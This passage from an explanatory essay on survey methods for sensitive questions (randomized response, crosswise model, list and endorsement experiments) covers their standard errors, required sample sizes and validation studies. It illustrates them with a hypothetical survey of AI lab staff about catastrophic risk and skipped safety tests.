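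The method also assumes that people are equally likely to disobey the device under both sets of odds. They may not be, since a "yes" is more incriminating when the device rarely forces one. The split sample detects people who say "no" when told to say "yes", so it misses anyone who gives the forced "yes" but lies when told to answer truthfully. If Anna is worried and does this, her answers look exactly like those of an honest colleague who isn't worried.

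Survey software could change some answers itself, which is called hard garbling. Respondents would then have no chance to disobey the instructions, but they would have to trust the software.

### Trusting a die on a screen

Respondents can easily trust a physical die, but it is hard to use in an online survey because they have to leave the computer to find one. Peeters, Lensvelt-Mulders and Lasthuizen (2019) argue in *A Note on a Simple and Practical Randomized Response Framework* that running the whole procedure on a computer may be more practical. However, respondents then can't check whether the computer is recording the roll.

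The Swiss students noticed this. Only 57 per cent of those who used a virtual wheel were convinced that it protected their answers, the lowest figure for any design. Another group silently picked one of twelve numbered boxes and then clicked a button to reveal an instruction in every box, so the software couldn't record which box they had picked. More of them were convinced that their answers were protected, but this design produced two of the three negative estimates. Distrust of the device can't have been the only problem, and the reluctance to give a false "yes" probably mattered more.

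To reassure participants, De Schrijver had them roll two dice on a separate website. The survey, on unethical behaviour at work, went to friends and acquaintances, who passed it on. Most of the 272 participants were highly educated and understood the instructions well, particularly for forced response, but they trusted the method only moderately. One wanted real dice. Another didn't believe the answers were secret because the survey could have saved his internet address. Some grew suspicious because their rolls had required honest answers to all three sensitive questions. Each roll had a 75 per cent chance of requiring an honest answer, so even fair dice should produce this result for 0.75³, or 42 per cent, of people.

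Protection can also backfire by drawing attention to the danger. When Höglinger and colleagues asked students whether they trusted the survey's privacy measures, just over 80 per cent of those who had answered direct questions did, compared with about 75 per cent for the randomized designs and under 70 for the virtual wheel. Yet students in most of the randomized groups correctly thought that anyone was less likely to find out what they had done. Between 57 and 66 per cent said they understood why the technique protected them, and those who did were much more likely to believe that it worked. But trust and understanding did not consistently predict who admitted to cheating, so explaining the technique better might improve people's opinion of the survey without making them more honest.

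One of the devices relied on people misjudging the odds. Students thought of an acquaintance's house number and answered the sensitive question if its first digit was between 1 and 4, and a harmless one otherwise. Those digits come up about 70 per cent of the time, because low first digits are more common, but many people would guess four in nine. If half of people answer "yes" to the harmless question, a "yes" is about 5.6 times as likely from someone whose true answer to the sensitive question is "yes" as from someone whose true answer is "no". Someone who thought all nine digits equally likely would calculate 2.6 times. A survey could hardly count on AI researchers making this mistake, and those who spotted it might wonder what else they weren't being told.

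### The safer answer in the crosswise model

The main attraction of the crosswise model is that neither "same" nor "different" sounds like an admission, and nobody has to say anything false. But one answer is still safer than the other. With the birthday statement, "same" lowers the manager's belief about Anna from 30 per cent to 13, and "different" raises it to 56. Höglinger and colleagues point out that finding the safer answer takes a thorough grasp of Bayesian updating, the rule for revising odds given new evidence. Most students couldn't do this, but many people at a frontier lab use the rule at work.

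An extended version of the model can detect some evasion. Half the employees get the statement that their mother's birthday falls between January and March, which is true of 25 per cent of people. The other half get the opposite statement, that it falls between April and December, which is true of 75 per cent. If 30 per cent of employees are believers and everyone follows the instructions, 40 per cent of the first half and 60 per cent of the second say "different", which adds up to 100. If one in ten employees always says "different" regardless, the shares rise to 46 and 64 per cent, which add up to 110. The extra 10 points are the share who ignored the instructions.

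Sayed, Cruyff and colleagues (2024), in *The Extended Crosswise Model Adjusted for Random Answering*, applied this check to four surveys about doping, each of 325 to 915 elite athletes, and estimated that 9 to 13 per cent had chosen "different" regardless of the truth.

The check works because these people prefer the same word in both halves. An engineer who works out which answer is safer would say "same" in the first half and "different" in the second, so the shares would still add up to 100. If one employee in ten did this, both halves would give an estimate of 22 per cent instead of 30, and the data would not show the error.

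The check also misses random answers. Someone who doesn't understand the task, or doesn't bother with it, says "same" or "different" equally often. This pulls the estimate towards 50 per cent, as careless counting did in the list experiment. If one person in ten answered at random, a true 2 per cent for the skipped test would again become 6.8 per cent, mostly false positives. When studies asked people whether they had answered a crosswise question at random, between 2 and 19 per cent said they had.

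Atsusaka and Stevenson, in *A Bias-Corrected Estimator for the Crosswise Model with Inattentive Respondents* (2020), estimate how many people answer at random by adding an anchor question, a second crosswise question whose sensitive statement is true of nobody. The statement might be that the respondent has paid a bribe to jump the waiting list for an organ transplant. If the estimate for that statement is 5 per cent instead of zero, about 10 per cent of people must be answering at random, and the researcher can correct the main estimate from 6.8 per cent back to 2 per cent. The correction assumes that people pay equal attention to both questions, but an unexpected question about transplant bribes might make some of them more attentive.

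Sayed and colleagues used a harmless control statement instead, "I am a licensed/accredited athlete", and fixed the second statement so that they knew the right answer for every person. Between 13 and 20 per cent got it wrong. Some of them didn't know they were licensed, because their sports association had arranged it. So Sayed and colleagues compared the doping estimates with and without the people who had answered wrongly. In one survey, the uncorrected estimate was 16.6 per cent. Allowing for people who always said "different" reduced it to 13.0, and leaving out those who got the control wrong reduced it to 11.4. Since a random answer is right half the time, this had removed only about half of the random answerers, so the researchers subtracted the same 1.6 points again and got 9.8. Giving less weight to people who had rushed through the survey then reduced the estimate to 5.5 per cent,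 with a 95 per cent range from zero to nearly 18.

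## How many respondents do the indirect methods need?

Before anyone answers, a researcher can roughly predict how wide an estimate's range will be, because the width depends mostly on the number of respondents and the noise the design adds.

Suppose a survey reaches 400 employees, picked at random from a much larger group in which 30 per cent put the chance of catastrophe above 10 per cent. Assume for now that everyone answers honestly and follows the instructions.

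### From one answer to a standard error

For a direct question, count each "yes" as 1 and each "no" as 0. If a share *s* of people say yes, a single answer has variance *s* × (1 − *s*), and the average of *n* answers has that variance divided by *n*:

variance = 0.3 × 0.7 / 400 = 0.000525

The square root is 0.023, so the standard error is 2.3 points.

With the die, 36.7 per cent of people say yes on average, including those who rolled a one. The standard error of that share is the square root of 0.367 × 0.633 / 400, or 2.4 points. The researcher then subtracts 1/6 and divides by 4/6. Subtracting a fixed number doesn't change the standard error, but dividing by 4/6 multiplies it by 1.5, to 3.6 points.

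The same steps work for the other two designs. With Warner's spinner at *p* = 0.8, 38 per cent say yes, the standard error of that share is again 2.4 points, and dividing by 0.6 gives 4.0. In the crosswise model with *p* = 0.25, 60 per cent say "same", the standard error is 2.4 points, and dividing the unrounded figure by 0.5 gives 4.9. The raw shares are about equally precise in all three designs, so nearly all the difference between the final standard errors comes from the division.

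Warner wrote the variance as a sum of two parts, where *t* is the true share of believers:

variance = *t*(1 − *t*)/*n* + *p*(1 − *p*) / (*n*(2*p* − 1)²)

The part before the plus sign comes from random sampling and is the same for a direct question, while the part after it comes from the spinner. At *p* = 0.8 the sum is 0.000525 + 0.001111 = 0.001636, and its square root is again 4.0 points. The formula also covers the die and the crosswise model, which are equivalent to spinners with *p* = 5/6 and *p* = 0.75. The die gives more precise estimates only because its odds protect respondents less.

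In a list experiment, 200 people get each list. Suppose the number of control items people count has a variance of 0.75, the average that Blair and colleagues found in past studies. The variance of the mean on the short list is 0.75/200, or 0.00375. On the long list, the sensitive statement adds 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 to the variance of each count, provided that believers and non-believers count the same number of control items on average. The variance of that mean is 0.96/200, or 0.0048. Subtracting one mean from the other adds their variances:

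0.00375 + 0.0048 = 0.00855

The standard error is therefore 9.2 points. The invented list about cooking and the piano has a slightly smaller standard error, 8.0 points, because its control items vary less. Its estimate of 35 per cent still has a 95 per cent range of about 19 to 51.

| Design | Standard error with 400 people | People needed for a margin of ±5 points |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 2.3 | 340 |
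| Die | 3.6 | 840 |
| Warner, *p* = 0.8 | 4.0 | 1,050 |
| Crosswise, *p* = 0.25 | 4.9 | 1,540 |
| List experiment | 9.2 | 5,500 |

*True share 30 per cent. The margin is two standard errors either way, and the numbers of people are rounded.*

A list experiment needs about 16 times as many respondents as a direct question to be equally precise. Blair and colleagues estimate about 14 times as many in a typical case, or 28,000 respondents to match a direct question put to 2,000.

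Indirect methods need even more respondents, relative to a direct question, when few people hold the sensitive view. In the 1991 survey, the list estimate of how many people would be upset by a black family moving in next door had a standard error of 5.0 points. Blair and Imai calculate that a direct question giving the same estimate would have had a standard error of 0.7 points, so the list needed roughly 50 times as many people to be as precise. A direct question becomes more precise as the true share approaches zero, but the noise from dice or control items does not shrink.

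In the earlier example, 2 per cent of staff saw a safety test skipped. With 400 respondents, the standard error for that share is 0.7 points with a direct question, 2.9 with the die and 8.7 with the list. To establish that the share is between 1 and 3 per cent, a researcher would need about 13,300 respondents with the die and more than 120,000 with the list. Even the smaller number is more than Anthropic and OpenAI employ together.

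### When the noise is worth it

A direct and an indirect question break even, with the same mean squared error, when:

bias² + variance of direct question = variance of indirect question

Solving for the bias gives the square root of the added variance. For the list this is the square root of 0.00855 − 0.000525, or 9.0 points. For the die it is 2.8 points, for Warner's spinner 3.3 and for the crosswise model 4.3. (The direct question's variance changes slightly when people lie, but this barely affects the results.)

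If the true share is 30 per cent, a bias of 9 points means that three in ten believers deny their belief. The die is worth using if about one believer in eleven would deny it.

These thresholds assume that the indirect question removes all the bias. If one person in ten says "no" whatever the die shows, the die method's average estimate is 24.5 per cent, and the direct question would have to be off by more than about 6 points for the die method to be more accurate. With 400 people, the die method's typical error would then be about 6.5 points, still well below the list method's 9.2 points when everyone answers the list correctly.

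Blair and colleagues reach similar thresholds for the list, assuming a true share of 50 per cent. With 1,000 respondents, the direct question's bias must exceed 5.5 points for the list to be the better choice, and with 2,000 it must exceed 4 points. They applied the same calculation to 264 past list experiments and found that in 98, the sample was so small that a direct question would probably have been more accurate. Some of those studies used refinements that made them more precise than the calculation assumes.

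Proving that people lie takes far more respondents than improving the estimate. The researcher has to compare the results of a direct question and a list, and both have errors. A real difference must be about 2.8 times its standard error for the researcher to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. Blair and colleagues calculate that with 1,000 people, the bias would have to exceed 16 points to be detected this reliably. If 400 lab employees answered the direct question and another 400 answered the list, the bias would have to be about 26 points, so nearly everyone who held the belief would have to deny it. A smaller gap between the two results would not show whether anyone had lied. Only 59 of the 264 past experiments were large enough for this purpose.

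### What 300 or 1,200 people can show

Suppose a researcher recruits 300 people at each of four labs. The table shows the range within which 95 per cent of estimates would fall if the true share were 30 per cent and everyone answered honestly.

| Design | 300 people at one lab | 1,200 people at four labs |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 25–35% | 27–33% |
| Die | 22–38% | 26–34% |
| Warner, *p* = 0.8 | 21–39% | 25–35% |
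| Crosswise, *p* = 0.25 | 19–41% | 24–36% |
| List experiment | 9–51% | 19–41% |

With 1,200 respondents, an estimate of 30 per cent from the list method would support the claim that a substantial minority of staff think catastrophe is a serious possibility, but it would be too imprecise to distinguish a quarter from a third. The die method could support a narrower claim, such as "between a quarter and a third", if respondents followed the die's instructions.

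If the list method gave an estimate of 30 per cent at a single lab, the researcher could conclude little more than that some employees hold the belief. The true share could still be half. With the same estimate from the die method, the researcher could conclude that believers are a minority but not a tiny one.

Neither design is good at tracking opinion from year to year. If a researcher repeated the list with 1,200 new people, the true share would have to change by about 21 percentage points for her to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the change. With the die, it would have to change by about 8 points.

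The four-lab figure also needs to be weighted by number of staff. If one lab has 5,000 staff and another has 500, interviewing 300 at each gives an employee of the smaller lab ten times as much influence on the average as an employee of the larger one. Weighting corrects this but makes the estimate less precise than the table suggests, because the estimate then depends mostly on the answers from the largest lab.

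### Comparing labs and teams

Comparing two equal-sized groups takes four times as many respondents as estimating one overall share with the same precision. If a researcher splits a sample in half, each half's estimate has twice the variance of the full-sample estimate. Subtracting one estimate from the other adds their variances, so the difference has four times the variance of the full-sample estimate and twice its standard error.

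For two labs with 300 respondents each, the standard error of the estimated gap between them is 15 percentage points with the list experiment and 6 with the die method. A real gap must be about 42 points with the list experiment, or 17 with the die method, to have an 80 per cent chance of being detected. Blair and colleagues find that even a list experiment with 2,000 people in total needs a gap of more than 20 points.

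Comparing safety staff with product staff is even harder because safety teams are small. Suppose 60 safety staff and 240 product staff answer, and 60 per cent of the safety staff and 40 per cent of the product staff hold the belief. The estimate of this 20-point gap would have a standard error of about 27 points with the list and 11 with the die. Recruiting more product staff would hardly reduce the error, because most of it comes from the small number of safety staff.

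In the earlier example of two teams that shaded their answers in opposite directions, the direct question made the gap 40 points too wide. The list would usually come closer to the true gap, but it couldn't reliably show which team was more worried.

A direct question works much better for comparing two groups if fear biases their answers equally. If it lowers the reported share by 8 points at each of two labs, the gap between the labs is still unbiased, with a standard error of about 4 points. It is hard to know whether the bias is equal, because a researcher would have to ask the direct and indirect questions at both labs and compare the difference between the two results at each, which combines the errors of four estimates.

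### When everyone answers

All the standard errors so far allow for chance in who was picked. If a lab has only 400 researchers and all of them answer a direct question, there is no such chance and the standard error is zero, though the answers may still be untrue.

The die still adds noise, because the number of yeses depends on the rolls. Among 400 people, that number typically differs from its expected value by about 7.5. Dividing by 400 × 4/6 gives an error of 2.8 percentage points.

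The list also depends on chance, because the software still splits the staff at random. If more of the piano players happen to get the long list, the estimate rises. Blair and colleagues derive a formula for the error among the people who were actually surveyed, which suits this case:

variance = (*t*(1 − *t*) + 4*V* + 4*c*) / (*N* − 1)

Here *N* is the number of people, *V* is the variance of the control count, and *c* is its covariance with the belief, which is zero if the two are unrelated. For the lab, the variance of the estimate is (0.21 + 3)/399, so the standard error is 9.0 points. Surveying the entire lab is barely more precise than sampling 400 people from a huge population, which gives a standard error of 9.2 points.

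Many real surveys would fall somewhere in between. Quatember and Freudenthaler (2007), in *Ein Vergleich randomisierter Antworttechniken bei Ziehen ohne Zurücklegen*, a German comparison of randomized response designs, give the formula for Warner's spinner when *n* people are picked from a group of *N*:

variance = *t*(1 − *t*)/*n* × (*N* − *n*)/(*N* − 1) + *p*(1 − *p*) / (*n*(2*p* − 1)²)

As *n* approaches *N*, the part before the plus sign shrinks to zero and the spinner's noise stays. Their example is a company that wants to know how many employees take office supplies home. They point out that nearly all published work on randomized response leaves out this correction, so its margins are too wide for small populations. The correction helps the direct question most:

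| Design | 400 from a huge group | 400 of 1,000 | All 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 2.3 | 1.8 | 0 |
| Die | 3.6 | 3.3 | 2.8 |
| Warner, *p* = 0.8 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 3.3 |
| Crosswise, *p* = 0.25 | 4.9 | 4.7 | 4.3 |
| List experiment | 9.2 | 9.1 | 9.0 |

*Standard errors in percentage points, for a true share of 30 per cent.*

The figures in the last column equal the break-even biases because both consist only of the noise that the design adds. A researcher who has surveyed everyone at a 400-person lab can't reduce that noise by recruiting more people, as a national pollster could, so 9 points is the lowest the list can reach there. At a company where all 5,300 staff answered, the noise would fall to about 2.5 points with the list and 0.8 with the die.

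She could ask the same 400 people to roll again and average the results, which would cut the die's noise from 2.8 points to 2.0 but weaken their privacy somewhat. In the crosswise model, repeating the question with the mother's birthday would not reduce the noise, because her birthday doesn't change.

### Recovering precision

The simplest way to improve a list experiment is a double list. If people's counts on the two lists are unrelated, using both halves the variance of the estimate and lowers the standard error for 400 people from 9.2 to 6.5 points. This assumes that seeing one list doesn't change how people answer the other.

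Choosing control items that offset one another also helps. Blair and colleagues report that it can cut the variance by 40 to 55 per cent. With 400 people, a double list with items as good as those in the invented example would have a standard error of about 5.6 points, and the break-even bias would fall from 9 points to about 5. But the researcher needs to know beforehand how staff will answer the control items, and piloting them uses up respondents whom a small lab can't easily replace.

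Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, used a carefully designed double list to estimate how many workers on Prolific, a website that recruits people for studies, had ever used AI to help complete one. They ran two pilots to choose control items and had each participant practise on a worked counting example. The list, answered by 1,996 people, gave an estimate of 14.2 per cent, with a 95 per cent range of 9.7 to 18.7. A direct question put to 504 others gave 11.3 per cent, with a range of 8.7 to 14.3. The list had the wider range even with about four times as many people, and the difference between the two estimates could easily have been due to chance.

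Another variant replaces the control items with an open-ended count, such as how many films someone watched last month. This removes the revealing top answer, because the count has no known maximum. But if the count follows a Poisson distribution, a standard model for the number of independent events, its variance equals its mean. At an average of two films, the simple difference in means would have a standard error of about 14.5 points with 400 people. Numerical examples in *Confidence interval for the sensitive fraction in Item Count Technique model* (2024) show that item count designs may need relatively large samples unless the researcher has extra information.

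In randomized response, the researcher can change the spinner's odds. With *p* = 0.9, the estimate from 400 people has a standard error of only 3.0 points. But a "yes" would then raise the manager's estimate of the probability that Anna is a believer from 30 per cent to 79 per cent, compared with 63 per cent at *p* = 0.8.

Aronow, Coppock and colleagues (2013), in *Combining List Experiment and Direct Question Estimates of Sensitive Behavior Prevalence*, ask everyone both a direct question and a list. They accept each direct "yes" as true and use the list only to find believers among the people who said "no":

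estimate = share who say yes + share who say no × list estimate among those who say no

Suppose a third of the lab's believers deny it when asked directly. Of the 400 staff, 80 say yes and 320 say no, including 40 believers. On average, the list estimate of belief among those who said no is 12.5 per cent, so the overall estimate is 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.125 = 0.30. The standard error falls from 9.2 to 8.2 points. In the studies by Aronow and colleagues, the method cut the variance by between 12 and 50 per cent.

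The combined method assumes that nobody falsely claims the belief, which may be wrong at a lab. In the safety team of 100 described earlier, 60 people believed that catastrophe was a serious possibility, but 80 said so. The list would find no believers among the other 20, so the combined estimate would be 80 per cent, the same as the direct question gives and 20 points too high. In the product team, where people hid the belief, the method would correctly give 40 per cent.

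Aronow and colleagues propose a check that uses the people who say yes directly. The sensitive statement is supposedly true of all of them, so their mean count should be one higher on the long list than on the short list. In the safety team the difference would average only 0.75, but with 80 people its standard error would be about 0.21, so the shortfall could easily be chance.

The method also removes deniability for everyone who says yes to the direct question. Someone who has just said no may keep her count low to stay consistent. Asking the direct question after the list avoids this second problem, but the long list may then influence the direct answer. In a trial with about 1,000 online workers, Aronow and colleagues randomly varied which question came first.

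The largest gain in precision that Blair and colleagues report came from using outside information. In a study of support for an anti-abortion ballot measure, Chou, Imai and Rosenfeld used the known vote totals to cut the variance of a list experiment's estimate by 88 per cent. A lab has no comparable totals for its employees' beliefs about catastrophe. It may have records of skipped safety tests, but a researcher with access to those records would have less need to survey employees.

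## Do indirect methods recover the truth?

A standard error measures only chance variation, not whether people who roll a die or count statements on a list are telling the truth. To check that, a researcher has to know the true answer already, which is rare on sensitive subjects.

Most studies do not check answers against the truth. Instead, researchers ask one random group directly and another indirectly, and if the subject is embarrassing, they treat the higher estimate as the truer one. They call this the "more is better" assumption. By that standard, list experiments did significantly better than direct questions in 63 per cent of the 48 comparisons in a 2010 count by Holbrook and Krosnick, cited by Kuhn and Vivyan in *The Misreporting Trade-Off Between List Experiments and Direct Questions in Practice*.

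The assumption that more is better suits direct questions, because hardly anyone confesses to something they haven't done. But indirect questions are harder to answer, and mistakes can raise the estimate. If 2 per cent of employees witnessed the skipped safety test, and a tenth of people answer a crosswise question at random, the estimate will be 6.8 per cent. A researcher who believed that more is better would then conclude that about seven in ten witnesses had lied when asked directly, even if all of them had told the truth.

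A larger sample would confirm that the gap between 2 and 6.8 per cent is real, but would not show what caused it. In *Controlling social desirability bias*, a survey about Islamophobia on a university campus, the extended crosswise model gave a significantly higher estimate than a direct question did, but the researchers wrote that their data could not show whether people had been more honest or more careless.

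### Pooled comparisons

Blair and colleagues made the largest collection of such comparisons, subtracting the list estimate from the direct one in 264 experiments. A plus sign in the table means the direct question gave the higher estimate.

| Subject | Expected distortion | Direct minus list | 95% range | Experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selling one's vote | Denial | −8 | −13 to −4 | 19 |
| Voting in an election | False claims | +7 | −1 to +14 | 10 |
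| Racial prejudice | Denial | +4 | −2 to +9 | 9 |
| Religious prejudice | Denial | −1 | −7 to +4 | 12 |
| Hostility to gay people | Denial | −1 | −8 to +6 | 16 |
| Acceptance of gay people | False claims | −2 | −19 to +14 | 5 |
| Opposition to an authoritarian regime | Denial | −8 | −16 to 0 | 13 |
| Support for an authoritarian regime | False claims | +14 | +7 to +21 | 21 |
| All subjects | Denial | −4 | −5 to −2 | 196 |
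| All subjects | False claims | +12 | +8 to +15 | 68 |

*Percentage points. These are the figures in the article's summary table. *Errata on Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020)* corrects eleven statements in the article's text that disagree with its data, one of which had the wrong sign.*

The biggest gaps appear where the respondent might fear a government, which fits social reference theory. But the average gap is a poor predictor of the bias in any single survey. For vote selling, Blair and colleagues expect the true bias in a new setting to fall between −25 and +8 points.

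The wording matters too. After Kenya's 2007 election, a survey asked some people whether a party or politician had given them money and others whether such money had decided their vote. The published counts imply list estimates of about 20 and 23 per cent. For receiving money, the direct question gave a similar figure. For being swayed by it, the direct figure was clearly lower. So people seem to have admitted taking the money but not selling the vote. (Nobody can be swayed by money they never received, so the second estimate should not exceed the first. A 3-point excess is well within chance.)

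The results on prejudice surprised Blair and colleagues, who suggest that people may sincerely hold the views they report, or that the list fails to reassure them. Rinken and colleagues think it is too hasty to conclude that people are candid about prejudice. If respondents often lower their counts, as some left-wing Spaniards seem to have done, the list estimate will be too low and may match a dishonest direct answer. Moderate biases also remain possible, since Blair and colleagues say they can rule out only average biases as large as 10 or 15 points in most cases.

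The study compares two methods without validating either, because nobody knows the truth about most of these subjects. Of the 166 list experiments with enough data to test for design effects, 160 passed, but the true pass rate may be lower because researchers may not publish lists that fail.

Careless counting can also produce a gap that looks like fear. A Russian poll put approval of Vladimir Putin at 89 per cent. If that figure were entirely sincere, but a tenth of the people given a list chose their count at random, the list estimate would be 0.9 × 89 + 0.1 × 50, or about 85 per cent, and the 4-point gap would look like false praise. More than a third of respondents would have to count at random for carelessness alone to produce the average gap of 14 points. That is hard to believe, so fear probably explains some of the gap.

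A later meta-analysis of list experiments (Ehler and colleagues, 2021) found that lists improved on direct questions by an average of 8.5 points, again assuming that a shift in the expected direction is an improvement. According to Rinken and colleagues, the results were disappointing for highly sensitive subjects, where the method should help most.

*A Meta-analysis of Studies on the Performance of the Crosswise Model*, by Schnell and Thomas, pooled 141 items from 33 publications. Crosswise estimates were on average 4.9 points higher than direct ones, with a 95 per cent range of 4.6 to 5.2. A gap of this size does not necessarily show greater honesty, because random answers alone produced a gap of 4.8 points in the example of the skipped test.

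Randomized response had a good reputation for years, largely because Lensvelt-Mulders and colleagues (2005) concluded in a meta-analysis that it produces more valid data than other methods. Most of the evidence again relied on the assumption that higher estimates are more accurate. Their review listed only five published studies that had checked the technique against known facts.

### A referendum with a known result

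In November 2011, Mississippi voted on a "personhood amendment" that would have declared that life begins at conception. In a poll the day before, 44 per cent of likely voters said they would oppose it, but 57.6 per cent of voters did. The polls were not similarly wrong about anything else on the ballot, which suggests that many opponents had kept their views from pollsters.

Rosenfeld, Imai and Shapiro, in *An Empirical Validation Study of Popular Survey Methodologies for Sensitive Questions*, compared survey answers with the official result. They took names from the public register of people who had voted, in 19 counties where opposition had been stronger than expected from support for the Republican candidate for governor. In those counties 65.3 per cent had voted no. Interviewers telephoned 2,655 of these voters and asked how they had voted, using a direct question, one or two indirect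 methods, or both.

When asked directly, 45 per cent of respondents said they had voted yes and 30 per cent said they had voted no. Most of the rest refused to answer or said they didn't know. Of those who reported a vote, only 40 per cent said they had voted no.

In the randomized response method, people tossed a coin and said "yes" if it landed heads or if they had voted yes. Among those who answered, 31.6 per cent said "no". Only no-voters whose coins landed tails should say "no", and half the coins should land tails, so the estimated share of no-voters is twice 31.6 per cent, or about 63 per cent.

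The study also tried an endorsement experiment, which never asks respondents about the sensitive matter. Half the respondents rated Phil Bryant, the governor. The other half rated "Phil Bryant, Governor of Mississippi, who campaigned in favor of the 'Personhood' Initiative". If the added words lower his ratings, the researcher infers opposition to the amendment. The average rating fell by only about a tenth of a point on a five-point scale, and the study used a statistical model to estimate the share of no-voters from that drop.

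| Method | People asked | Did not answer | Average error | Typical error in one county |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 2,655 | 19% | −23.6 | 24.2 |
| List experiment | 1,352 | 2% | −14.9 | 16.8 |
| Endorsement experiment | 1,841 | under 1% | +6.9 | 11.8 |
| Randomized response | 943 | 13% | +4.0 | 7.5 |

*Errors in percentage points, weighted for nonresponse and compared with the official count in each of the 19 counties.*

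This is the best single result for randomized response, but only about 5 per cent of the voters the survey tried to reach took part, so the people who answered may have voted differently from their counties as a whole. That could explain part of the direct question's error, but it can't easily explain the differences between methods, since the survey assigned the methods at random.

Some people also seem to have mishandled the coin. Everyone had voted, so the correct answer in a practice round was always "yes", but about 8 per cent said "no". When asked afterwards how the practice coin had landed, 65 per cent of those who replied said heads. Rosenfeld and colleagues recalculated the estimate assuming that some people had never tossed the coin, and it fell to 54.9 per cent. This is still much closer to the truth than the estimate from the direct question.

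The list experiment failed the test for design effects, which estimated the share of one type of respondent at an impossible minus 3 per cent (p = 0.003). The poor result may therefore reflect this particular list more than list experiments in general.

An endorsement experiment in a lab might ask staff whether they favour compulsory outside testing, and tell a random half that a campaign to pause AI supports the idea. Nobody could work out an individual's view of the campaign from the answer. But the method measures attitudes towards a person, group or policy. It couldn't count the people who saw the company skip a test, and it would be awkward for finding out who puts the risk of catastrophe above 10 per cent. It is also noisy. In the Mississippi study, which had 940 people per method, its standard error was about twice that of randomized response. Researchers usually compensate by asking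 several such questions, which take up much of a short survey.

### When protection looks like a trap

Rosenfeld and colleagues rate randomized response among the most private of the four methods. But in their design, the coin flip could require a respondent to say "yes" but never "no", so anyone who followed the instructions and said "no" revealed a vote against the amendment.

That weakness may have helped the method work. In Mississippi, a forced "yes" was the respectable answer, so nobody had to confess falsely. In the Swiss survey of student cheating, a forced "yes" was an admission of cheating, which probably explains the negative estimates there.

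John, Loewenstein, Acquisti and Vosgerau (2018) ran nine experiments on randomized response, published as *When and Why Randomized Response Techniques (Fail to) Elicit the Truth*. They found that the noise the technique adds can make people worry that an innocent answer will be taken for an admission. Some of the technique's estimates were lower than those from direct questions, some were less accurate, and some were negative.

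The finding makes sense from the respondent's side. Ben, the engineer who puts the risk of catastrophe at 2 per cent, can simply say so when asked directly. With a die, he might have to say "yes" to a statement he thinks is silly, which would give his manager some reason to count him among the worriers. The technique makes answering a little safer for people like Anna by making it a little riskier for people like Ben.

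A survey designer could choose the forced answer to suit the team. On a product team where confidence is the approved view, a coin that forces only "no" would mean that no one had to answer "yes" falsely, but anyone who did answer "yes" would reveal their real view. On a safety team, the approved answer may be "yes". A die that can force either answer protects everyone, because any answer might have been forced, but some people will have to give an unwelcome one.

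Wolter and Preisendörfer (2013) tested randomized response on people who had been convicted of an offence. The true share of offenders was therefore 100 per cent, so any shortfall has to come from people who denied the offence or ignored the instructions. Höglinger and Diekmann (2017), in *Uncovering a Blind Spot in Sensitive Question Research*, list this study among those where the technique worked less well than expected. Because the sample contained only offenders, the study couldn't reveal false positives.

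### Checking people one by one

Kuhn and Vivyan could look for both kinds of error. After the 2017 general elections in New Zealand and Britain, they ran list experiments on not voting with 3,455 people in New Zealand and 3,189 in London. They or their collaborators then looked up respondents in the marked electoral rolls, which show who voted. They found a definite record for nearly all the New Zealanders and about four-fifths of the Londoners.

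A list experiment never reveals any one person's answer, but it can estimate the non-voting rate separately for voters and non-voters. Among non-voters, the estimate should be 100 per cent, and any shortfall is the share the method misses. Among voters, it should be zero, and anything above that is the false positive rate.

| Survey and method | Nonvoters it missed | Voters it counted as nonvoters |
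|---|---|---|
| New Zealand, direct | 29% | 0.2% |
| New Zealand, list | 39% | 7.5% |
| London, direct | 27% | 1.5% |
| London, list | 43% | 7.9% |

More than a quarter of nonvoters lied when asked directly, and there is no sign that the list made them more honest. Its miss rates are very uncertain because the surveys included few nonvoters. In New Zealand, the true rate could be anywhere from 6 to 73 per cent. The evidence on false positives is stronger, at least in New Zealand, where the list raised them by 7.3 points (95 per cent range 2.1 to 12.5). The 6.4-point increase in London could be due to chance.

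Both lists had passed the standard checks, and both looked better than the direct question under the more-is-better rule. The London results show how this can happen. Of the 2,554 people in the list analysis, 336 (13.2 per cent) had not voted. The list in effect counted 192 of them as non-voters, along with 175 people who had voted, for a total of 367, or 14.4 per cent. The direct question gave 10.7 per cent in a group where the true share was 12.9 per cent. The list came closer to the true share even though it made more mistakes than the direct question.

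The errors cancelled in the group figure only because the number of nonvoters the method missed happened to match the number of voters it miscounted. They would not have cancelled if only 2 per cent of Londoners had stayed at home, because the method would have missed far fewer nonvoters and miscounted just as many voters.

Kuhn and Vivyan estimate that between 7 and 14 per cent of respondents gave careless counts, whereas earlier simulations had assumed 3 per cent. In London, 12 per cent of the sample answered quickly and could not recall the first or last statement on the list. The list did far worse with these people than with everyone else, but even among the rest it did no better than the direct question.

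From this they work out when a list should misclassify fewer people than a direct question. If careless counts average out at 50 per cent, the break-even point is:

share of holders who lie when asked directly = share who count carelessly / (2 × true prevalence)

If 7 per cent of respondents answer carelessly and 30 per cent of staff hold a belief, a list experiment does better than a direct question once about 12 per cent of believers would lie when asked directly. For a trait that 9 per cent have, the threshold is 39 per cent. For the skipped test, which 2 per cent saw, it is 175 per cent, so the list would do worse even if every witness lied. The error from careless answers is separate from noise, and more respondents would not reduce it.

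### Traits that nobody has

Records on individuals are hard to get, but Höglinger and Diekmann tested the crosswise model without them by asking about things that are true of almost no one. In a German online survey of 1,685 people, they asked whether respondents had ever received a donated organ or had Chagas disease, a tropical infection. When asked directly, none of 548 people claimed a transplant and two of 547 claimed the disease. The crosswise model gave estimates of 8 and 5 per cent.

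In the same survey, the crosswise estimate of heavy drinking was 12 points higher than the direct one. Without the transplant question, that would have looked like a success for the crosswise method.

If random answers were the only cause, false positives of 8 per cent would mean that 16 per cent of people had answered at random. But false positives can also arise when the harmless statement is true more or less often than the researcher assumes. Suppose nobody has the sensitive trait, and the researcher expects 25 per cent of mothers to have birthdays between January and March. If 28 per cent of respondents think their mother does, perhaps because some are guessing, then 28 per cent answer "different". The crosswise model doubles any such error, so its estimate is 2 × (28 − 25), or 6 per cent. When Höglinger and Diekmann dropped the harmless questions whose assumed rates seemed wrong, the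 estimate for transplants fell from 8 per cent to 6, and the one for Chagas disease from 5 to 1.

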